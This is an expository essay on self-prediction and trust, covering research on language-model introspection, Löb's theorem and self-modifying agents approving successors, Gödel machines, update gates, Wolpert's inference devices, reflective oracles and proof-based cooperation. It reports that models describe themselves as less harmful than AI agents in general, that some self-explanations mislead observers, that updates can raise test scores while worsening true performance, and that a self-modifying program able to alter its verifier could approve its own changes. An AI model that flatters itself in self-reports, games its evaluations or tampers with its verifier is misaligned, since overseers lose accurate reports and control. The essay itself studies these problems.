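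With a copy, the treasurer can check for this by running it once with the extra money in the account and once without, though she can only catch leaks she thinks to test. If the copy does the same thing both times, she can safely act on her prediction. If it pays only when the money is missing, topping up the account exactly when she expects a payment will always make her wrong. She could instead top it up every day, so that the balance doesn't reveal her prediction, and correctly predict that the program will refuse.

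### Do language models know themselves best?

Alice predicts Bob by running his program. If neither of them could run it, many people would expect Bob to predict his behavior better than Alice, because he has access to his own thoughts. Researchers have tested whether language models have this advantage, which they call privileged access.

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict properties of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave the same model the original prompt and compared its actual answer with its prediction.

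Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. If only the examples mattered, the second model should have predicted the first at least as well as the first predicted itself, especially if the second was more capable.

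On types of task that were not in the training data, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behavior more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8 percent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

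Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the word they would have produced and then reading off its second letter. This would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. Writing a story takes hundreds of these computations in sequence, and a model that must answer at once can't do them all. An outside observer with a copy of the model can let the copy write the story and then look up the name.

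In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that self-simulation would count as privileged access but deny that it would show a model monitoring its own internal states. They also reexamined a different test, in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well as the models, so a model can pass this apparent test of self-knowledge using only the information in the question.

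### Similar models and wider tests

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama may have more to do with similarity than with self-knowledge, since the two models differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models and no fine-tuning. They measured which of two nearly identical sentences a model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. Some of the models were near twins that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. If models could introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin. Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and that being the same model added nothing beyond the effect of similarity.

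*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. On this reading, models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but this doesn't require explicit awareness of their own processing. A close relative of a model may therefore be as good a source of predictions as the model itself.

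Another test uses the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed comparing a model's judgment of its own temperature with another model's judgment based on the same prompt and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. The review concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

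Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint such as "Hint: B". They trained both Qwen3-8B and a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen3-8B got the whole prediction right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

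Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on a much broader set of behaviors, mostly from real user conversations. The task was to predict whether a particular edit would change a model's behavior. In one example, a third model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained both Qwen and Llama on nearly 24,000 claims about how such edits would affect Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model was better at predicting itself than the other was at predicting it.

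Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. The effect may be fragile, or it may need more training to appear across a wider range of behaviors. Earlier work by Binder and colleagues gives some support to the first explanation. They found no self-advantage when models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama 70B scored 74.5 percent when predicting its own behavior, and GPT-4o scored 76.5 percent when predicting Llama's.

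Blandfort and Pawar asked about something closer to what a safety auditor would want to know, namely how a model tends to behave across many situations. Their models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its measured behavior. Other sources did at least as well:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
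|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's answers fit its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fit other models' behavior. Frontier models did not describe themselves significantly better than small ones did. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models reported lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. The models seem to have a reasonable picture of how AI assistants behave, which they adjust in their own favor when asked about themselves.

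### Training a model to predict itself

Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own record could improve narrow self-predictions while also changing the behavior being predicted, so the model partly described its earlier self. They call this a fixed-point problem. The description has to remain true after it has affected the model, just as an announced election forecast has to remain true after voters have heard it.

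Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's description of its behavior can sometimes stay accurate as that behavior changes. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints, the framing of a story or a user's stated role affected its answers, using explanations that were correct for the model before training. They also penalized changes in its behavior, but some occurred anyway. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time on the three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the original model better than the trained one. When Guo and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in the hint task, changes that shifted its answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction. This is some evidence that the answer and the explanation came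 from shared computation, as the self-simulation account suggests.

An agent's explanations of its own answers can also help an observer predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed other models one of a model's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the observers' errors. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which is evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the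 men and women, it chose to swerve.

An auditor who can run the model has less need for its self-reports. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could learn what a model would do in one of their hypothetical situations by putting it in that situation. Karvonen and colleagues had to bar the outside predictors in their study from trying the edited prompts, because a single batch of responses would have given them the answer.

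## Can an agent prove that it, or its successor, is trustworthy?

An auditor who runs a copy of an agent learns what it will do on one input. But an agent that can rewrite its own code has to decide in advance whether a new version will behave well on inputs that neither version has seen. A cautious agent might insist on a proof. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old one has to show that those proofs are reliable, and two theorems of mathematical logic limit what a proof system can prove about itself.

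### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, with axioms and rules that a computer can check. T can describe computations, so it can describe the checking of its own proofs. The sentence of T that means "T proves φ" is written □φ. T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and T can express this as ¬□(0 = 1).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency, ¬□(0 = 1). The proof uses diagonalization to construct a sentence G that means "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove □G, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G states. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

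Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this from consistency to truth:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ expresses a kind of self-trust, namely that if the proof system can prove φ, then φ is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can trust itself about φ only when it can already prove φ. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1.

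Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T⁺ be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom.

1. T⁺ proves ¬□φ, because □φ would give φ, which contradicts the new axiom.
2. If T⁺ were inconsistent, then ¬φ would lead to a contradiction in T, and T would prove φ. So if T doesn't prove φ, T⁺ is consistent. T⁺ can follow this argument too.
3. From steps 1 and 2, T⁺ proves its own consistency.
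4. By Gödel's theorem, T⁺ is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

### Approving a successor

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked out what this means for a self-modifying agent. Their agent has a default action for every situation and a component it doesn't fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester can propose a different action, but it must attach a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if it finds a mistake. As long as T proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well in expectation as its default, however unreliable the suggester is.

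Suppose the payment program works this way, and call an action safe if it will never lead to the company's account being overdrawn. The program pays an invoice only if the suggester supplies a proof in T that paying is safe. Otherwise it does nothing. One day the suggester proposes a faster replacement with the same design and the same proof system. The obvious argument for approving it is:

1. The replacement will act only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
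2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. So the replacement will take only safe actions.

The old program can establish step 1 by reading the replacement's code. Step 2 is the sentence □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove Safe(a) for every action, including emptying the account the day before wages are due. If T is useful as a filter, it doesn't prove that every action is safe, so it can't prove step 2, and the old program has to reject a replacement that its designers can see is fine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves in a repeating pattern.

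The obstacle affects only replacements whose safety depends on reasoning they will do later. The old program could easily approve one that checks a $500 limit immediately before every payment, if that limit were all it had to guarantee, because the proof would depend only on the code and not on what T proves. The old program could also approve a replacement whose every action it could calculate in advance, but a smarter successor is useful because it finds actions that the old program wouldn't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, who use the term "Vingean principle" for the idea that an agent able to predict its smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. The agent therefore has to reason more abstractly about how its successor will choose, which they call Vingean reflection. They think real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal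 proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of this kind of reasoning.

Adding step 2 to T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, which can justify approving successors that use T but not successors that use the stronger theory itself. If designers instead wrote a theory whose axioms included step 2 about itself, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every action safe, and the program would approve anything. Fallenstein and Soares show how such self-trust goes wrong with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it can wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument,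 so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also prevents a serious mistake, and a remedy has to avoid reintroducing it.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two programs can cooperate by proof. In this version, if T proves, for all sufficiently large k, that a certain claim about k is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols, then the claim has a proof that short once k is large enough.

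### Help from a stronger theory

An outside verifier can prove step 2 and approve the replacement if it reasons in a strong enough theory instead of T. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent and that everything they prove about numbers is true. If T is ZFC itself, mathematicians can prove it consistent by assuming a further axiom, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set.

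An outside auditor who reasons only in T can't prove step 2 either, even if the program never learns her conclusions. Secrecy could solve the problem with a contrapredictive agent, but here the verifier needs stronger axioms. It has to trust them without a proof, because the stronger theory can't prove its own soundness. The stronger theory also won't reassure someone with serious doubts about T, because it normally includes T's axioms and so is inconsistent if T is.

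A verifier can avoid step 2 by waiting for the replacement's proofs. When the replacement produces a proof that paying a particular invoice is safe, anyone can check it line by line. The proof uses finitely many axioms, and a person who accepts those has reason to accept the conclusion, whatever else T may prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* mentions a related fact, that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. ZFC can't prove the general statement that every such set is consistent, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A verifier can similarly check individual proofs, but has to be there for every decision, and the replacement has to wait for each check.

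### Theories that trust the next theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest proposal gives the agent a stronger theory than its successor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add axioms stating that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, after seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can't use the argument again. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones this, and every generation has weaker axioms than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

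Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which an agent using any one of them can trust the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. This trust covers only statements of the form "at every time *t*, this holds", where a computer can check each time separately. "The account is never overdrawn" has this form if the program's environment is computable. The same is true of other safety properties (requirements that something bad never happens) if a computer can recognize a violation.

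Consistency alone justifies this limited trust. If the account were going to be overdrawn on day 90, a step-by-step calculation up to day 90 would prove it, so a consistent theory couldn't also prove that it never happens. "The button will be pressed at some time" has a different form, so the limited trust doesn't support the procrastinating agent's argument. Fallenstein and Soares also show how to compare the total rewards of two actions using only statements of the permitted form, provided that later rewards count for less and their total weight is finite and computable. Under this limited trust, an agent can rely on its successors' proofs that they will avoid a disaster, but not on a proof only that they will eventually get something done.

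Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric approach uses the same theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified number, and agents prove that things will go well for κ steps. Roughly, the axioms let an agent accept whatever its successor proves, with κ − 1 in place of κ. Each act of trust uses up one step, but no particular generation runs out of steps because κ has no fixed value. But the guarantee lasts for an unspecified number of steps rather than forever. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, reports that this approach avoids the procrastination paradox, while another of the 2013 proposals, "Marcello's Waterfall", does not.

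*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the rules for reasoning about belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. An agent using such a logic must give up at least one of the standard principles behind the theorem.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a complete design for a program that uses proofs to improve itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it should maximize. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches to the rewrite, which can replace all of the code, including the searcher.

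Schmidhuber proved that such a switch is optimal in the sense that switching now is better than waiting for whatever rewrite the searcher might find later. This follows because leaving the code alone includes continuing to search. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. A mathematician outside the machine can make that assumption, but the machine can't prove it.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine therefore runs into the Löbian obstacle when it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms. They also conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on as before. To do that, it would have to show that it wouldn't do just as well unchanged. But it can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything, and one of those proofs might happen to make it switch to the best possible program.

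That conclusion seems too strong. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but whose initial program starts with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. Even with the best luck, the unchanged machine would miss the rewards available during that phase, so the proof that a rewrite is better doesn't depend on consistency. The objection is stronger when a rewrite's value depends on what the new version will later discover, which is the more interesting kind of self-improvement.

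Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and adds that humans couldn't do much about such improvements either. But people can adopt axioms that the machine lacks, including the assumption that the machine's own axioms are consistent.

### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that settles for high probability may be able to avoid its limits. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues, which handle paradoxical sentences about their own probabilities, also come to trust their later conclusions. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full version of that work, gives an example. An inductor can estimate how likely a claim is on the assumption that it will later assign the claim a probability above 95 percent. In the long run, that estimate will be at least 95 percent, even if the inductor's current probability for the claim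 is low.

This trust needs an exception for sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor learns that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, then the sentence is false, and the inductor should disagree with its later self. If it learns only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. The theorem therefore gives the inductor only approximate information about its later beliefs.

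An inductor also learns to expect that its underlying proof system, if consistent, will produce no contradiction within any specified period, however long. This expectation is compatible with Gödel's theorem and weaker than a proof of consistency, which would cover all time. But these guarantees concern the same inductor's later beliefs, not the actions of a redesigned successor. Using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

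In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turned from beliefs to decisions. They defined one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they use their original beliefs to evaluate each possible response to a situation, as if committing to a response before learning which situation they would face.

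Their main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a later response is worth no more than having the later self choose it unprompted, so an agent that expects its later self to choose the best response gains nothing by modifying itself. The agent needs to know only the rule its later self will follow, not the action the rule will select, and in this respect the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

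The conditions are demanding. Each modification can change only one response, and the environment can't reward or punish the modification itself. The agent also can't have certain coordination problems with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, though it would earn more if it could force both choices to be green.

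The most questionable condition is that the agent must not underestimate the value of its later choice, even though it doesn't know what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the estimate to be off by some amount ε, in which case the agent may prefer a modification by at most ε. Removing that preference entirely would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, across all the modifications it could make.

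Trust in this sense doesn't imply that either agent is safe. A program designed to empty the company's account could completely trust a successor with the same purpose. Tiling theorems are about preserving properties an agent already has, so someone else still has to establish that those properties are good.

### Checking every change

The company could instead have an outside verifier examine every new version before it runs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automated gates that accept or reject proposed updates, and proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other update. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This update is another contrapredictive agent, with the gate's verdict as the prediction.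 Using a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time doesn't help, because a deterministic gate could then go through all the possible coin flips and always be right by adopting the more likely verdict.

A gate can still be sound if it rejects some improvements, including Moser and colleagues' troublesome update. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a broader undecidability claim about self-modifying systems, but that claim also concerns a general method for all of them.

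In practice, developers usually replace proofs with tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. Moser and colleagues show that a gate with a time-limited test and a finite list of proposals can reliably find an update that improves the test score, if the list contains one. But they also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. Suppose the company tests its payment program on 1,000 invoices. If each new version handles one more of these correctly but mishandles two more kinds of invoice outside the test, every version will pass even as the program gets worse.

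Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) recommends automatically improving the evaluation so it keeps up with the system. This may catch failures that a fixed test would miss, but the company then needs a reason to trust each new evaluator.

A verifier can prevent this kind of drift by proving that every version meets the same specification, rather than checking whether it scores better than the last one. Suppose a sound verifier proves that each version keeps payments within $500 and can't replace itself without the verifier's approval. The hundredth version then has the same guarantee as the first, and no version has to trust its successor's reasoning. But the company has to prevent the program from modifying the verifier, since a program that could do so could approve its own changes.

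## What happens when two agents try to predict each other?

Alice can predict Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does and keeps her prediction to herself. If Bob is trying to predict Alice too, they can't both have more computing power than the other. Unlimited power for both wouldn't help. In an example adapted from Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), someone asks Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and at the same moment asks Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so exactly one of them will be wrong.

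### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, had already proved a general version that covers anything that predicts, observes or remembers. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it faces.
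- The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

The device is an embedded predictor, so the history of the universe fixes both its setup and its answer. Now let Γ be something the device might find out, such as the weather at noon. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x such that in every history with X = x,

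Y = 1 exactly when Γ = γ.

A forecaster weakly infers whether noon will be cloudy or clear if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" This is a weak requirement because, as Wolpert points out, a device can meet it even when it is right by accident. That makes it more striking that some devices can't meet it.

No device can weakly infer its own conclusion, because it would need a setup in which Y = 1 exactly when Y = −1. The theorem about two devices needs one further condition. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other's conclusions:

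1. Suppose that device 1 weakly infers device 2. It then has a setup x₁ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Y₂ = 1?", so Y₁ = Y₂ whenever X₁ = x₁.
2. Suppose that device 2 also weakly infers device 1. It then has a setup x₂ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Y₁ = −1?", so Y₂ = −Y₁ whenever X₂ = x₂.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible when Y₁ is 1 or −1.

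The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or any particular law of physics, and it applies even to devices that could solve the halting problem. It also doesn't use the revelation condition, so neither device has to hear the other's answer. Each device's guarantee of being right already requires a particular relation between the two answers, and the two requirements conflict.

Strong inference is more demanding. A device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any possible setup and, in each case, correctly answer either question about the resulting conclusion. Wolpert compares this to a universal Turing machine's ability to simulate any other machine. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. So a universe contains at most one universal device, meaning one that strongly infers all the others. The paper's abstract shortens this to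 "no universe can contain more than one strong inference device," which is too broad if taken literally, because several devices can each strongly infer some weaker one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem only prevents the two guarantees from holding together, so Alice may still be right about Bob every time. Alice and Bob can also both be right about particular facts. For example, if each has to say whether the other will answer yes, both can say yes and be right. Alice can also correctly predict that Bob's program will pay an invoice while Bob correctly predicts that hers will ship the goods.

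The conflict also depends on distinguishability. If Alice faces "Will Bob answer no?" only when Bob faces "Will Alice answer no?", both can be right, because one can say yes and the other no. Wolpert also shows that three devices can weakly infer each other in a circle even though every pair is distinguishable. For example, Alice answers questions about Bob, Bob about Carol, and Carol about Alice. To be right, each must either match or reverse the next person's answer, depending on the question. All three can be right if the number of reversals is even. A questioner can choose any two questions freely and then pick the third to make that number even, so every pair remains distinguishable. If all three questions can vary independently, the contradiction returns.

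The theorem is also much weaker if the devices only have to be right with high probability. Wolpert scores accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. In one of his examples, the conflicting setups rarely occur together. If each of the two conflicting combinations has a probability of 2 percent, both devices score about 0.98. But if each device has two setups and an independent coin toss selects between them, the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. Both devices could score 0.5, for instance, by being right 75 percent of the time. If Alice is always right under the same coin tosses, Bob does no better than chance.

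### Learning to predict an opponent

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other's behavior. Game theorists often model them as Bayesian players, who start with a probability for each strategy the opponent might have, revise these probabilities after every round, and choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Their theorem applies to infinitely repeated games and requires each player to start by giving a positive probability, a "grain of truth," to what the others actually do.

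That requirement is hard to meet, because what the others do depends on their own beliefs about everyone else. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets it. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each considers only opponents that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any beliefs about such opponents is another strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is predicting, which can't be true of two agents predicting each other.

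The difficulty is greatest in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. Alice wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. Whenever Bob can predict Alice, he does the opposite, so he is a contrapredictive agent. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random with equal probability. Each can then know the other's strategy perfectly and still predict the other's choice no better than chance.

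John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in games like this, no set of strategies can have four attractive properties at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list them as follows:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
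- **Purity.** For every randomized strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomized one would take with at least some fixed probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

The theorem also assumes that no action is always at least as good as the alternatives, and that a player would rather see the opponent's move than reveal its own. Roughly, the argument for matching pennies takes Alice's nearly best reply and uses purity to replace it with a deterministic strategy. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy gives Bob one that beats her in every round. Since Bob's strategy is also in the set, Alice should learn to predict it and start winning, which contradicts her losing every round.

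Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the payoffs. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After this change, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so the players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, at least one would see how to win and would play that move, so the prediction would fail. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium.

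### Reflective oracles

An oracle, in the theory of computation, is an imaginary component that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a kind that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A program can ask whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. It may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*, and sometimes also if the program might never finish.

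A contrary program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* were above 0.5, then 1 − *q* would be below 0.5, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making *q* zero. If *q* were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, making *q* 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 0.5. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly in that case.

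A program that pays exactly when the announced probability of payment is below 0.5 makes any announced probability wrong. It can't do this to a reflective oracle, which only answers yes or no to whether the probability is below 0.5. When the probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle answers randomly, so the program has no definite answer to contradict.

No ordinary program can do exactly what a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one. The program answers more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever its answers break the rules. The answers eventually settle down, although there is no general way to tell when they have. A reflective oracle can't be used to solve the halting problem, because its random answers leave out too much information.

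With such an oracle, an agent can count every program that uses the oracle among its hypotheses about an opponent, including agents just like itself. Suppose it has to choose between actions α and β, with expected values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 0.5. If α is better, the answer is yes, and if β is better, the answer is no. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing. The agent's best reply is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle, so other agents of this kind already have it among their hypotheses. This solves the grain of truth problem for a set of strategies that includes every computable one.

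Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set contains randomized strategies with no suitable deterministic counterpart, and so lacks purity. Foster and Young's argument fails because there are only countably many programs, so the payoffs can't shift by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

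Wyeth and colleagues proved that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known, repeated game. If the players don't know the game, they may never learn it. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always shows heads. The player who wins only a third of the rounds could easily do better, but both players started out nearly certain that any deviation would lead to zero payoff forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling solves this problem. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. When all agents do this, the probability that any given agent is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

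All these agents must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, except perhaps for semi-cooperative agents such as members of a common culture. The assumption is more natural when an agent predicts itself, and they use the oracle to construct an agent that chooses each action by predicting its own later ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) goes further, with agents that treat themselves as part of the environment they predict. In matching pennies, though, Alice can learn only that Bob will show heads half the time, even with a shared oracle.

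### Cooperation by proof

Circular prediction can be an advantage when both players want to do the same thing, unlike in matching pennies, where one wants to match and the other wants to differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two players who can't respond to each other's choices both defect and get $1 each.

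Suppose a buyer and a supplier each submit a program to play once on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code. In the 1980s Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no other program can exploit either. But renaming a single variable in one copy would make both defect. If the programs instead simulated each other, neither would ever finish.

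Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot works like this:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent cooperates with fairbot
    if a proof exists, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

If the proof system T proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Now suppose both programs are FairBots, and let A mean "the buyer's program cooperates" and B mean "the supplier's program cooperates".

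1. The buyer's code implies □B → A.
2. The supplier's code implies □A → B.
3. A proof of "A and B" provides proofs of both parts, so T proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The payment program couldn't approve its successor because T couldn't prove the equivalent of step 3, that an action is safe if T proves it safe. Here the programs' code makes step 3 true, since a proof that both will cooperate causes both to cooperate. Mutual defection would have been equally consistent, but neither program searches for a proof of defection.

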